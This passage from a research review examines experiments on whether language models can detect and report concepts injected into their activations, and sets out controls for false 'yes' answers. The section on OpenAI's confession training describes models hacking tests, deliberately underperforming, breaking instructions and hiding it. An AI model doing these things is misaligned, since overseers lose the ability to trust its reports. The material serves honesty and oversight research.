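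Lindsey ran his experiments before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, and there appear to be no published detection rates on his question for newer frontier models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), an Anthropic study of Sonnet 4.5, examined states that arise without injection. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers found the direction in activation space that, averaged over a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to say that word now or later. When they asked the model to count to five and introspect, its activations pointed towards "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the prompt or the reply. The researchers conclude that the model can report a small set of representations like these, but not the much larger amount of processing around them. "I can't observe that" may therefore be true of most of what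 happens inside such a model.

### An injected vector is an unnatural state

During training, a model never encounters vectors added to its residual stream. Earlier layers compute an ordinary state from the text, whereas an injected state is added partway through the network. Any mechanisms that let the model report ordinary states may therefore not respond to injected ones. A model that fails to report an injected "bread" vector might still be able to report that it is unsure of an answer. Lindsey acknowledges this limit and adds that a vector may represent something besides the word the researcher intended. In that case, the grader could mark an accurate report as wrong.

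Detecting an injected concept doesn't necessarily mean that a model can access the states behind its normal answers. The standard question is about an intrusion, and those states are not intrusions. A model could be good at detecting foreign activity yet have no access to its reasons for recommending one product over another.

In another experiment, which comes closer to ordinary use, Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and wrote the model's reply himself, for example "bread". When he then asked whether the model had meant to say that, it usually called the word an accident. But if he added the "bread" vector while the model read the sentence, Opus 4.1 more often accepted the word as its own. Adding the vector after the forced reply didn't have this effect. The model apparently used its earlier state to judge whether it had intended the word.

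This effect was strongest when the injection was slightly more than halfway through the network. Injection at two-thirds depth, which worked best for the detection question, didn't produce it. Lindsey concludes that the two tasks rely on different mechanisms, so a model that fails one may still have the access that the other requires.

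## When a correct answer is not a report of an internal state

An injection can lead to a correct "yes" even when the model has nothing to report. For example, it might make the model answer "yes" to almost any question, or leave odd wording in the transcript that reveals the injection. Before researchers can call a report suppressed, they have to show that the "yes" would have been a report of an internal state.

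### A general push toward "yes"

Sham trials can't show whether injection makes a model say "yes" to everything. To test that, a researcher keeps the injection and asks a question whose answer is obviously "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into Llama-3.1-8B at the words of one sentence and asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought there. They measured its answers in *logits*, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no" is the natural logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no". Without an injection, this difference was −3.96, so the model strongly favored "no".

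Injection at the first layer pushed the model toward "yes" in general, which looked like detection. At the highest strength, the model scored 97.3% on detection after the researchers corrected for its usual preference for "no", and its detection answers shifted toward "yes" by an average of 3.19 logits. The same injection shifted its answers to the factual questions by 3.22 logits. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999.

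Hahami and colleagues then ran two tests that such a push can't help the model pass. In one, they injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked the model which sentence it was. They moved the injection through all ten positions, so a preference for a particular sentence or number wouldn't help. The model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. In the other test, the model had to say which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, and it was right up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model could do both tasks only when the injection was in the early layers.

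Information about the injection therefore reached the model's answers, although its "yes" conveyed none of it. This looks more like a failure to use the information than a suppressed report, since nothing suggests that the information affected the yes-or-no answer. However, the model's attention goes to the disturbed words, so it might pick the same sentence in reply to any question that begins "which sentence". Asking an unrelated question of that form would test this.

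The choice of control question matters because the same push can change the probability of an answer by very different amounts. A push of 3 logits raises a 50% chance of "yes" to 95%, but it raises a 0.01% chance to only 0.2%. A researcher who looks only at probabilities could miss a large push on a question with an obvious answer.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues put 34 control questions to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. On those with obvious answers, injection changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points. On the detection question, with a document in the prompt that explained how introspection could work, injection raised that probability from 0.8% to 39.9%, a shift of about 4.4 logits. The same shift would raise a one-in-100,000 chance of "yes" to only about 0.08%, so the results on the obvious questions can't rule out a general push toward "yes" of that size.

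Questions on which the model is less certain are a better test. Its answers shifted by up to 8 points on questions with no settled answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and by up to 25.8 points on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Under several prompts, answers to the questions people often get wrong shifted more than answers to the detection question. An ideal control question would have "no" as its correct answer and the same starting odds of "yes" as the detection question.

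The control question should also resemble the detection question in form. Lederman and Mahowald found little sign of a general push toward answering "yes" when they tested Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B on 20 ordinary questions. They then wrote false questions in the style of the injection prompt. For instance, they told Qwen that they could give it the sensation of having hands and would do so on half of the trials. In one of the settings where detection worked best, the injected model said it could feel its hands 29% of the time. Asked in the same format whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, it said "yes" in 16.3% of its coherent replies, though it always said "no" without an injection.

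Detection rates in those settings were higher than either figure, so the push doesn't account for all of the effect, but taking it into account makes the model's estimated sensitivity much lower. Qwen's average detection rate at that layer was 53.9%, which would give a d′ of about 2.4 against a 1% false-alarm rate on sham trials, but about 0.65 against the 29% for hands. The second comparison is rough because the 29% comes from a single injection strength, but it is closer to what researchers want to know, which is whether the model says "yes" to this question more than to similar false ones.

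Lederman and Mahowald also injected Qwen while it read a transcript about another model, and asked whether that other model had received an injection. The transcript contained no evidence either way. For many injection layers, Qwen said "yes" as often as it did about itself. For early layers, it said "yes" much less often about the other model, which the researchers first took as a sign of direct access to its own state. They dropped this interpretation after finding that an equally long prompt about Qwen itself also produced low rates of "yes". When they used a short prompt about another model, the gap narrowed but often didn't close, so Qwen may have some real advantage on questions about itself.

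### Clues in the visible text

Lindsey's rule about order excludes some reports that a model infers from its own altered words, but the wording can be odd without naming the concept. A *text-only control* measures how much a model can infer from the transcript alone. The researcher shows the same transcript to a model that has received no injection and asks the same question. If this model says "yes" as often as the injected model, the injected model may have relied on the text.

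Lederman and Mahowald ran a limited version of this control. They replaced the model's first reply in the standard prompt, "Ok", with the concept word, so that the model appeared to have said "Bread" for no reason. Without an injection, neither Qwen nor Llama ever claimed to detect a thought. One strange word was not enough to produce a "yes", though a whole paragraph of altered text might be.

The timing of Qwen's answers supports the same conclusion. In many replies, the model's first word showed whether it claimed to detect anything, before it had written any altered text. Wrong guesses about the concept came about 12 words into the reply. Correct ones came later, at about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and 43 words for those at layer 35. The model couldn't have based a "yes" at the start of a reply on reading that reply, but it could have worked out the concept's name that way.

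Pearson-Vogel and colleagues designed their experiment so that the model read the same text with and without the injection. They wrote the model's first reply in advance and removed the concept vector before asking the question. They also supplied the words "The answer is" and measured the probability that the next word would be "yes". Any difference in that probability must have come through the results the model had stored for earlier tokens, so the sham trials also serve as a text-only control.

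A related criticism is that injection makes models less certain and so weakens a confident "no" without the model detecting anything. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that uncertainty wouldn't help the model identify *which* concept they had injected. They gave it a numbered list of nine concepts, in a different order each time, and measured which number it favoured. A lingering tendency to say an injected word such as "bread" doesn't help the model choose that word's number in the list.

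The score was *mutual information*, which measures how much can be learned about the injected concept from the model's choice. Perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts would give 3.17 bits, and choices unrelated to the injection would give zero. The best of the 24 prompts gave 1.66 bits, which is hard to explain by uncertainty alone. However, that figure comes from layer 62 of 64, and the information declined before the output.

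The result also doesn't show that the model recognised the concept as injected. Lederman and Mahowald object that the effects of an injection can persist without the model registering that they came from an injection, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this. If "bread" is still active in the stored results, the model may choose item 7 simply because it fits the context best. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found the most information about the concept under a prompt where the model detected injections no better than chance.

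Clues in the text can mislead researchers even in experiments without injection. Li Ji-An and colleagues gave a model example sentences labeled according to its own activations, and it learned to predict the labels of new sentences. They interpreted this as self-monitoring. But some labels came from a probe trained to separate ethical violations from harmless acts, so a model could do well by judging whether the act in a sentence was wrong, such as telling a crying baby "I hated her". Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe, so that it picked out a direction in the model's activations with no obvious meaning. The model's accuracy then fell close to what it would have scored by always giving the most common label.

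That fall shows that the original result didn't require self-monitoring. It is weaker evidence that the model can't monitor itself, because a direction fitted to shuffled labels may also be harder to learn from examples. Another result from Singh and colleagues avoids this difficulty. Gemma-3-27B correctly predicted a label for how strongly a remembered fact, such as "Paris", persisted in its activations when the prompt suggested "Rome" 48% of the time. A simple classifier given only the initial representations of two words, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 57% of the time.

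### Noticing an anomaly without knowing its source

A model could also answer "yes" because it detects something unusual, even if it can't tell whether the cause is in its activations or its prompt. Singh and colleagues tested this by adding trials in which they left the activations unchanged but put statements such as "You are obsessed with [concept]" in the prompt.

In one version, the model had to choose between two answers, that the researcher had injected a thought or that the researcher had done nothing. Gemma-3-27B claimed an injection on none of the sham trials, 10.9% of trials with a real injection, and 48.5% of trials with a manipulated prompt. The comparison is a little unfair, because an instruction to be obsessed with trumpets is a reason to think that someone is trying to plant a thought, and the two answers gave the model no other way to report this.

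The three-answer version removes this difficulty by telling the model that a third of trials involve an injection, a third a manipulated prompt, and a third neither. The table shows Llama-3.1-70B's answers when the prompt was formatted as a conversation.

| What the researchers did | Answered "neither" | Answered "injected thought" | Answered "manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
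| Injected a thought | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

The model noticed most injections but divided its answers almost equally between the two causes. It could tell them apart only slightly. When it reported an intervention, it chose "injected thought" 52% of the time after a real injection and 38% after a manipulated prompt, and results varied a lot between concepts. Other models did no better. Llama-3.1-8B answered almost at random after either intervention, and Qwen2.5-72B nearly always said that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues tried several layers and strengths and reported the settings at which each model did best, so an unlucky choice of layer probably doesn't explain the failure.

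Singh and colleagues conclude that success on the original question may reflect general anomaly detection and not introspection. But the location of the anomaly matters for the question of access. On an injected trial, the prompt is ordinary and the only anomaly is in the activations. If the model answers "yes" more often than it does to matched false questions, it must be using information about its activations. Similarly, a person who feels dizzy may not know whether the cause is a drug or a moving floor, but they have still noticed something about their own condition. Singh and colleagues grant that the two-answer test meets the condition of privileged access, but they dispute the stronger claim that the model treats its activations differently from its input.

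The weaker claim is enough to separate missing access from suppression, as long as researchers describe the information correctly. These models may have access to information that something is unusual, but little access to information that someone altered their activations. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found much the same in Qwen, which did about as well when the prompt wrongly described the injection as fine-tuning. A model that denies anything is unusual while a signal of the anomaly is affecting its answer may be suppressing a report, but a model that denies only that someone altered its activations may lack that information.

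### Detecting an injection without knowing the concept

The wrong guesses in Lederman and Mahowald's experiment suggest that models often have no access to the injected concept. Across 821 injected concepts, Qwen's usual wrong guess was "apple". Llama 3.1 405B also guessed "apple" more than any other word, in 21.3% of its wrong answers. If the models had partial access to the content, a model injected with "trumpets" should sometimes have guessed "music" or "brass". Instead, the wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever the injected concept.

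Part of the explanation may be that "apple" is Qwen's default word. With no injection, Qwen gave "apple" a probability of 97% when asked to name a word, but only 2.1% when asked for the first word that came to mind. Llama hardly favours "apple" in either case. The researchers don't know where the habit comes from, but they compare it to the confabulation that Nisbett and Wilson described in people.

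A visible hint also helped Qwen name an injected concept more than it helped Qwen detect one. When the researchers put the concept's name in the model's first reply, Qwen's rate of correct naming rose by up to 17.7 percentage points, while its detection rate rose by up to 11.4.

By contrast, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that prompts that improved Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's detection also tended to improve its choice of concept from the list (correlation 0.68). This suggests the two abilities share a mechanism in that model. They found no significant correlation in the two larger models they tested, so perhaps neither result applies to models in general.

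A model that reports an unusual thought but wrongly identifies it as "apple" isn't necessarily suppressing the correct answer, "bread". It may have reported everything it had access to.

A model may also name the injected concept correctly without being influenced by the injection. The 821 concepts included "lemon" and "banana", and the grader had instructions to accept related concepts, so a model that always said "apple" could sometimes have been marked right. Researchers can estimate how often this happens by scoring each guess against the concepts from other trials. Only accuracy above that rate suggests that the injection influenced the name.

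### Words that bypass the state

Even a name that beats this comparison may not be a report, because the added vector makes its own concept word more likely. In an injection experiment, the intervention is supposed to create a state that then causes the report. But the intervention can also cause the words by another path, which Morris and Plunkett called *causal bypassing* in a 2025 essay. The answer is then correct and depends on the intervention, but it would have been the same if the model had no access to the state. Hahami and colleagues cite causal bypassing as their reason for testing detection rather than naming.

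The general push toward "yes" is another example. A concept vector may happen to point partly in the direction that makes "yes" more likely than "no", so injecting it produces the correct answer almost mechanically.

Researchers often test whether any disturbance would produce a "yes" by injecting a random vector of the same length as the concept vector. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that such vectors hardly changed the probability of "yes", and concluded that the effect wasn't a general result of disturbing the activations. But two vectors of the same length can disturb the model by different amounts. In a space with 5,000 dimensions, a random vector typically has only about 1.4% of its length along any particular direction, and most of it is likely to lie along directions that have little effect on later layers. A concept vector comes from differences between real activations, so it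 lies along directions that the model uses. A random vector of the same length may therefore barely affect the model, in which case "no" would be the right answer.

A fairer control matches the two vectors on how much they disrupt the model's output. The researcher first runs the model on neutral text and records the probability *p* of each possible next word, then adds the vector and records the new probabilities *q*. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how far the predictions have moved:

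*D* = Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*)

The sum is over all possible next words, and the researcher averages *D* over many texts. They then lengthen the random vector until its average *D* equals the concept vector's, and ask the detection question with each vector.

If the model says "yes" equally often in both cases, its answer probably depends on the amount of disruption, not the concept. It could still have access to the fact that something disturbed it, so this result alone doesn't show that access is missing. If it says "yes" more often with the concept vector, disruption of the output can't be the whole explanation. The match is imperfect because two vectors can change the final predictions equally but have very different effects in the middle layers. A useful second comparison is a vector computed from the same activations after randomly shuffling which prompts are labeled as containing the concept.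 This vector should resemble real activations more closely than random noise does.

Matching for disruption doesn't by itself rule out bypassing, because only the concept vector makes the concept word more likely. When the task is to name the concept, the researcher also has to remove the vector before the model answers and ask for a number from a shuffled list.

### The minimum set of controls

A researcher who wants to treat "yes" as a report of an injected state needs at least the controls in this table. The last row applies only if the researcher also claims that the model can identify the content of the state.

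| Control | What it tests |
|---|---|
| The same question without an injection | How often the model says "yes" anyway |
| The same injection with false questions that match the detection question in form and in starting odds | A push toward "yes" or toward uncertainty |
| Identical text in both conditions, or a text-only control | Clues in the model's own words |
| A manipulated prompt with normal activations | Whether the model can tell an internal anomaly from an external one |
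| A random vector matched for disruption of the output | A response to disturbance in general |
| A choice from a shuffled list after the injection ends, scored against mismatched concepts | Default guesses and words that the injection produces directly |

A model that fails on the manipulated prompt may still have access to the fact that something is unusual, which limits what the researcher can claim from that prompt. The false questions are more decisive, because a model that says "yes" to them as often as to the real question has given no evidence of detection.

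Researchers looking for suppressed reports have to repeat these controls after every change to the model or the prompt. If a new prompt raises the rate of "yes" on matched false questions as much as on the detection question, it has only made the injected model more agreeable. A "yes" that appears only in the model's probabilities or intermediate layers needs the same controls, since an injection can push those toward "yes" as well.

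## Changing the question, the instructions and the incentives

A researcher who suspects that a model can detect an injection even though it answers "no" can change the prompt. Suppose the weights and the injected vector stay the same, and the new prompt gives no clue about whether there was an injection. If the model can now tell injected trials from sham trials, it must be using a route from the state to the answer that its weights already contained, because a prompt can't create a new one.

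A different answer under a new prompt doesn't show that the information was reaching the answer under the old one. The old question may have triggered a stock denial, made the model require very strong evidence before answering "yes", or left the route from the information to the answer unused. To tell these apart, a researcher also has to look at what happened inside the model when it answered "no".

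The new prompt can reveal a response to the injection even if "no" remains the more likely answer. In a post about the Qwen experiments, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues describe a model as an ecosystem of circuits, some of which push toward "yes" or "no" regardless of what the experimenter has done. If the probability of "yes" rises only when there was an injection, something in the model is responding to the injection.

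### Twenty-four prompts for the same question

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with every combination of four descriptions of the intervention and six choices of background document. The accurate description was that the researcher can inject concepts into the model's activations. The false one referred to fine-tuned weights. The vague one was only that the researcher could make a concept "more salient", and the poetic one included a question about whether anything was echoing.

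The background document was either absent or one of five texts of similar length. The most relevant text said that models can introspect, explained how later tokens can draw on stored results from earlier ones, and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The others were a poetic text about salience, a history of introspection in human psychology, meaningless Latin filler, and a cheerful text about gardening. The gardening text, used to test whether an encouraging tone was enough, opened like the text on introspection by correcting a mistaken belief, in this case about growing vegetables on a balcony.

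The researchers scored each prompt by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the probability of "yes" on injected trials and the probability of "no" on sham trials. A model that ignores the injection scores 50%. With the accurate description and no document, Qwen scored 50.1%. The text on introspection raised this to 69.6%. No other document raised it above 57%.

The text raised Qwen's probability of answering "yes" after an injection from 0.3% to 39.9%, while the false-alarm probability rose only from 0.2% to 0.8%. If these average probabilities are treated as hit and false-alarm rates, d′ rose from about 0.13 to 2.15 and the criterion fell from 2.8 to 1.3. Qwen's greater readiness to say "yes" can't be the main explanation for the extra hits, because if d′ had stayed at 0.13, a false-alarm rate of 0.8% would have corresponded to a hit rate of only 1.1%.

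The text also increased the information about *which* concept was present, measured near the end of the network, from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. A lower threshold for answering "yes" wouldn't by itself cause this increase.

However, the planted state varied slightly between prompts. The researchers added the concept vector throughout the first message, which included the document, so a longer document meant more injected tokens. The Latin filler controls for this. Under the accurate description, the filler had only a minor effect, so the content of the text on introspection must have mattered there. Under the vague description, accuracy was 68% without a document and 72% to 84% with one, and it was highest with the filler. Qwen can't have learned anything about introspection from mock Latin, so the extra injected tokens may be why it helped.

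The vague description produced high scores with every document, but it was paired with a different question, about whether some concept seemed particularly salient. If "bread" is still active in the stored results, "yes" is correct even if the model has no information that anyone intervened, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge. The high scores are good evidence that Qwen can report that a concept is prominent, but much weaker evidence that it can report an injection.

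The researchers suggest two reasons why the vague question worked better than the accurate one when no document was provided. The vague wording may avoid triggering a trained denial of internal states, in which case the accurate question led to suppressed self-report. Or Qwen may represent what is prominent but not what someone did to its activations, in which case it lacks access to the fact that the accurate question is about.

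Qwen's response to the accurate prompt suggests that its "no" was automatic. After explaining that half of the trials were controls, the prompt stated that a concept had been injected into the message, even on sham trials. Qwen still gave "yes" a probability of only 0.2%. A model that weighed the evidence in its prompt would probably be less sure of "no". However, the result doesn't show that Qwen had any information about the injection.

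The larger models responded differently to the same documents. Qwen2.5-72B scored 55% with the accurate description alone and between 79% and 94% when the researchers added any of the documents. It scored highest, 96.6%, with the false description and the poetic text about salience. So a prompt can improve detection without describing the experiment correctly.

Llama-3.3-70B's score instead fell from 75.2% with no document to 37.9% with the text on introspection, largely because it answered "yes" on 97% of sham trials. These figures imply that it answered "yes" on about 73% of injected trials, which gives a d′ of roughly −1.3. Its answers still depended on the injection, but it was less likely to answer "yes" when there was one.

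Uncertainty could produce this pattern. An injection that reduced Llama's confidence in its answer would raise the probability of "yes" when the starting answer was "no" and lower it when the starting answer was "yes". Questions with obvious answers can't rule out this explanation. To do that, researchers would have to choose a separate set of questions for each prompt, with "no" as the correct answer and matched starting odds.

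The results of other controls can also change with the prompt. Random vectors raised Qwen's probability of "yes" by only 0.24 points on average, but by 10.9 points when the researchers combined the vague description with the poetic text. Concept vectors raised it by 45.1 points under that prompt, so random vectors don't account for the whole increase, but testing them under a different prompt would have underestimated how much of it they could produce.

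### Changing what the model gains by saying yes

A prompt can also change the consequences of an answer. Signal detection theory predicts what this should do. An observer who wants the best average result should say "yes" when the evidence exceeds

*k* = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′

where β is the product of two ratios. The first is the probability of a sham trial divided by the probability of an injected one. The second compares the stakes: how much better a correct "no" is than a false alarm, divided by how much better a hit is than a miss.

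For a model with a d′ of 2 and equal stakes, β is 1 and the best threshold is 1 when half of the trials are injected. This gives 84% hits and 16% false alarms. If the threshold is instead set for injections on only 20% of trials, β is 4 and the best threshold is about 1.69. Hits then fall to 62% and false alarms to 4.5%. Language models may not set their thresholds this way, but the example shows that a reward for saying "yes" can raise the hit rate without changing d′, which makes it a poor test of access.

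*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* used changes of this kind to test other explanations for a "yes". The study tested Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B on seven versions of the prompt, with the same injections each time. The table compares six of them with the standard prompt.

| Change to the prompt | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A model that detects nothing may discuss any concept it chooses | Whether "yes" is a pretext for discussing the injected concept | Moderate detection, no false positives |
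| The prompt rewards detection but penalises mentioning any concept | Whether "yes" is only a lead-in to the concept's name | Moderate detection, no false positives |
| The prompt puts the injection rate at 20%, when it is really 50%, and asks for caution | Whether detection survives a stricter threshold | Moderate detection, no false positives |
| The answer must follow a rigid yes-or-no format | Whether the effect depends on free wording | Less detection in Gemma but not in Qwen |
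| The prompt describes injections as strong associations, or words on the tip of the tongue | Whether hints about the state help | Less detection, more false positives |
| The prompt doesn't mention injections and asks "Notice anything unusual?" | Whether the model reports the state without knowing what to look for | Less detection, more false positives |

The first two changes address a weakness of the standard question, which is that "yes" leads naturally to a sentence about the concept and "no" doesn't. A "bread" vector could therefore favour "yes" just because that answer leads to talk of bread. This advantage disappears when the prompt lets the model say "no" and then talk about bread. Detection continued under that prompt, so the advantage can't be the whole explanation for it.

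The penalty makes the same test stricter, because the prompt now says the model will be penalized for writing a sentence about bread. But the model receives no actual reward or punishment, and if it ignores such statements, its continued "yes" rules out very little. A researcher can check whether the model ignores the penalty by testing whether adding it makes the model name the concept less often.

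Telling a model that injections are rare helps test whether it is guessing. A model that based its answers on the stated odds would say "yes" equally often on injected and sham trials, whatever the odds. Gemma and Qwen produced no false positives under the standard prompt, so a prompt that encouraged caution couldn't lower that number. The models still detected many injections when the prompt discouraged "yes", so it is unlikely that they were only giving the positive answer a researcher seemed to want.

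None of these changes turned a consistent "no" into an accurate "yes", but they support the claim that the reports depend on the injection.

### Rewarding honest disclosure

Developers can also reward disclosure during training. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes a method in which the model gives its usual answer and then a second output, the confession. The main answer earns reward for qualities such as correctness and helpfulness, while the confession earns reward only for honesty. The model therefore earns more reward if it admits that it hacked a test, deliberately underperformed or broke an instruction.

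Rewarding a model's answer and its admission separately changes its incentive to conceal. Suppose cheating on a task earns one point if the grader doesn't notice. If one score covered both, a model that admitted cheating would lose the point. With separate scores, it keeps the point for the task and gains another for the admission. OpenAI compares this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in and still keep the reward.

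According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior*, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way on tasks designed to provoke scheming, hacking or ignored instructions. In its confession, the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions it received and assesses whether it followed each one. Researchers can often check these statements. For example, if the instructions forbade editing a test file, researchers can compare the confession with the file's history.

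A true confession of this kind still needs a text-only control, in which a second model writes the confession from the same transcript. Deliberate underperformance would be a more useful case, because a wrong answer can look like an honest mistake. If researchers induced the underperformance themselves, for instance with a separate instruction that they later removed from the transcript, they could test whether the model's confessions distinguish it from honest mistakes when an outside reader can't.

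Training for confessions also changes the weights, so the inference from a fixed model no longer applies. A model that starts to confess accurately may already have had the information but no incentive to report it, or it may have learned a new way to examine its work. Only a comparison with the model before training could distinguish these explanations.

A researcher who wants to keep the weights fixed can instead offer a reward in the prompt. The reward should depend on whether the report is true and be equal for a correct "yes" and a correct "no", because rewarding disclosure itself would mostly lower the model's threshold for saying "yes". Experimenters can apply this rule when they inject concepts, since they know which reports are true. They can't apply it to a question such as whether the model is unhappy, because nobody knows the correct answer, and a change in the model's answer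 may reflect only what the offer seemed to encourage.

### Prompts that invite a performance

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also tested whether detection depends on the model answering as a chat assistant. When the researchers removed the role labels, dropped the chat formatting or had the "user" answer in place of the assistant, Gemma detected fewer injections but still made no false claims. When they turned the exchange into a story about an AI describing its internal state, or a dialogue between a researcher called Alice and an AI called Bob, the model began to confabulate. It may have done so because a story is more interesting if the AI notices an injected thought.

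A background document can have a similar effect. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues combined the accurate description with the poetic text, which urges the reader to trust whatever stands out, Qwen gave "yes" a probability of 47% without any injection, and injecting a concept lowered that probability. Someone who tested only injected trials could easily have concluded that the prompt worked, because a model that normally answers "no" was saying "yes" fairly often.

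Sham trials can reveal that a prompt encourages "yes" answers in general, but not that it hints at the injected concept. If the prompt mentions baking, a model may name "bread" without using the injection. The prompt therefore has to be identical across concepts as well as across injected and sham trials. A prompt that increases false alarms can still be useful, since vgel and colleagues found that Qwen identified injected concepts better under prompts that put it "in the mood" to report introspection.

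### Asking can change the state

A question is new input, so it changes the activations from which the model answers. In *Don't Ask*, Nicolas Martorell and Bruno Bianchi measured this change in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They trained linear probes for four states they called wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity, and followed each model through 100 conversations of ten turns.

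After every reply, the researchers asked the model to rate its state from 0 to 9. They left these questions and ratings out of the continuing conversation, so the model never saw them in later turns. They compared the probe's reading at the start of each rating with its reading at the start of the next ordinary reply. The text before these two points was identical except for the last message, which was either the rating question or the simulated user's next remark.

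The rating question moved the probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the previous reply, which didn't mention any internal state, moved it just as far. Readings at the start of consecutive ordinary replies had a median correlation of 0.50, but the correlation fell to 0.12 when one of the two readings followed a rating question.

The ratings matched the state after the question better than the state before it. Among model-state pairs with a reliable positive link, the probe's reading before the question explained 2.0% of the variation in ratings, and its reading afterwards explained 13.6%. The second figure may overstate access, because the same computation produces both the later reading and the rating, and the probe may partly detect the number the model is about to give.

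A rating that disagrees with the earlier state may therefore be a fair report of a state that the question itself produced, rather than an uninformed or suppressed report. But even then the ratings weren't very specific. A rating was more closely linked to the probe for its own state than to the probes for the other three in only 9 of the 32 combinations.

This problem affects concept injection less, because a later question can't change the injected vector's effects on tokens the model has already processed. The question can still change how strongly the concept remains active at the position where the model forms its answer. Researchers should therefore measure the concept at that position under both wordings before concluding that the answer changed because the model stopped denying the concept.

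### Why a failed prompt shows little

One prompt that produces accurate reports shows that a route from internal state to report exists, but prompting alone could rule out such a route only if every possible prompt failed. In Singh and colleagues' test, for example, Qwen2.5-72B nearly always answered that nothing had happened, yet Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reached accuracies above 79% with the same model once they added almost any text to the prompt. The two experiments differed in more than their wording, but the first result clearly didn't mean that the model lacked all access to injections.

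When researchers try many prompts, a useless one may look effective by chance. If each of 24 useless prompts independently had a 5% chance of looking effective, there would be a 71% chance that at least one did. Chance is unlikely to explain the effects in Qwen because they are so large and consistent. For smaller effects, researchers should choose the prompt using one set of concepts and then measure its accuracy on another.

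A model's failure to report an injected state is more informative when the prompts are varied, as when Ferrara tried several wordings and answer formats for injected pain. It is most informative when the prompt has made the model willing to say "yes", because a model that answers "no" on every trial could have any sensitivity. Suppose a reward for correct detection makes the model say "yes" on half of 1,000 injected trials and half of 1,000 sham trials. Its estimated sensitivity (d′) is then zero, with a margin of error of about 0.11, and reluctance to say "yes" can no longer explain the failure.

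A null result under strong incentives is better evidence of missing access than a "no" to a neutral question. It still isn't proof, because a model could hide what it has access to by answering at random, or the incentive may only make it readier to say yes without making it use that access. The researcher also has to show that the incentive works on something the model can report. For example, the same prompt should improve its reports of a stronger injection that it already detects some of the time. If it doesn't, the incentive may be ineffective, and the failure on the original state is only weak evidence of missing access.

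## Reading the state from activations, answer probabilities and confidence

If no prompt or incentive makes a model report an injected state, a researcher can look for the state inside the network while the model answers "no". An external probe is the readout furthest from the model's answer, because the researcher trains it and the model never uses it. The logit lens is closer because it uses the model's own output matrix, but it applies that matrix to layers where the model doesn't. Graded outputs, such as the probability of "yes" or a stated confidence, are closest because the model itself produces them. A signal in a closer readout is harder to dismiss as information that the model never used.

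### Open-Weight Masked Introspection

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) compared reports with probes in eight open-weight models from seven families, the largest with about 15 billion parameters. Ferrara altered part of a model's computation while it processed a question from a standard benchmark, then asked the model whether its computation had changed and how sure it was. Most of the over 78,000 measurements involved the residual stream at layer 16, but tests on three of the models also covered individual attention heads and other layers.

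Unlike concept injection, these interventions (setting some activations to zero, for example) don't give the model a concept such as "bread" to name. Ferrara could therefore score only whether a model detected a change. He compared the intervention trials with sham trials, random perturbations and a text-only control.

The reports hardly depended on the interventions. Ferrara measured this with the *AUROC*, the probability that a random intervention trial scores higher for "something changed" than a random sham trial, counting ties as half. Across 11,216 pairs of trials, the AUROC was about 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. An *equivalence test*, which checks whether the data rule out every effect above a given size, ruled out an advantage over chance of more than 0.15 percentage points (p < 0.0001).

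That bound comes from only two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The comparison across all eight models also came out at chance, but it had just 508 pairs. The bound also applies only to what an overseer could learn from the reports, not to what the models have access to. In the eight-model comparison, Qwen reported no change on essentially every trial, while Mistral reported a change on 94.9% of intervention trials and 89.5% of sham trials. With such extreme thresholds for reporting a change, even a model with good access would give almost the same answer every time.

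Linear probes did much better on the same two models. On 48 examples held back from training, a probe at layer 16 correctly detected whether there had been an intervention 95.8% of the time in Qwen and 75% of the time in Mistral. Probes at layers 20 and 24 made no errors in either model, and a probe at layer 31 in Mistral, which has 32 layers, also made none. With 48 examples, a perfect score is still compatible with a true error rate of about 6%.

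Ferrara averaged activations over the prompt positions, so these probes show that the information survived into late layers, but not that it reached the position where the answer begins. He did find it there in his later study of injected pain.

To check that his method could detect accurate reports, Ferrara also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to make them. He trained it on 800 examples, and in half of them an intervention replaced the activations at three token positions with a random direction. The trained model then made no mistakes on 100 trials with new directions and 100 sham trials. Its d′ of 5.15 is the maximum for this test, because Ferrara scored each perfect rate as if the model had got half a trial wrong, to keep d′ finite. A faulty scoring procedure therefore doesn't explain the other models' failure, although training may have given this model a new skill.

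Ferrara describes several gaps in his controls:

- He wanted the random perturbations to disrupt the output as much as the interventions did. He achieved this for Qwen2.5-7B, but the perturbation for Mistral was about 40% too disruptive, and for the other six models he matched only the size of the perturbation.
- The text-only control used a copy of the same model, the weakest of the three observers he had planned. A stronger one would have made the test harder to pass, so this matters little for a null result.
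- He hadn't yet checked whether the altered components affected the model's answers to the benchmark questions. A model may have little to notice if the component wasn't doing anything.
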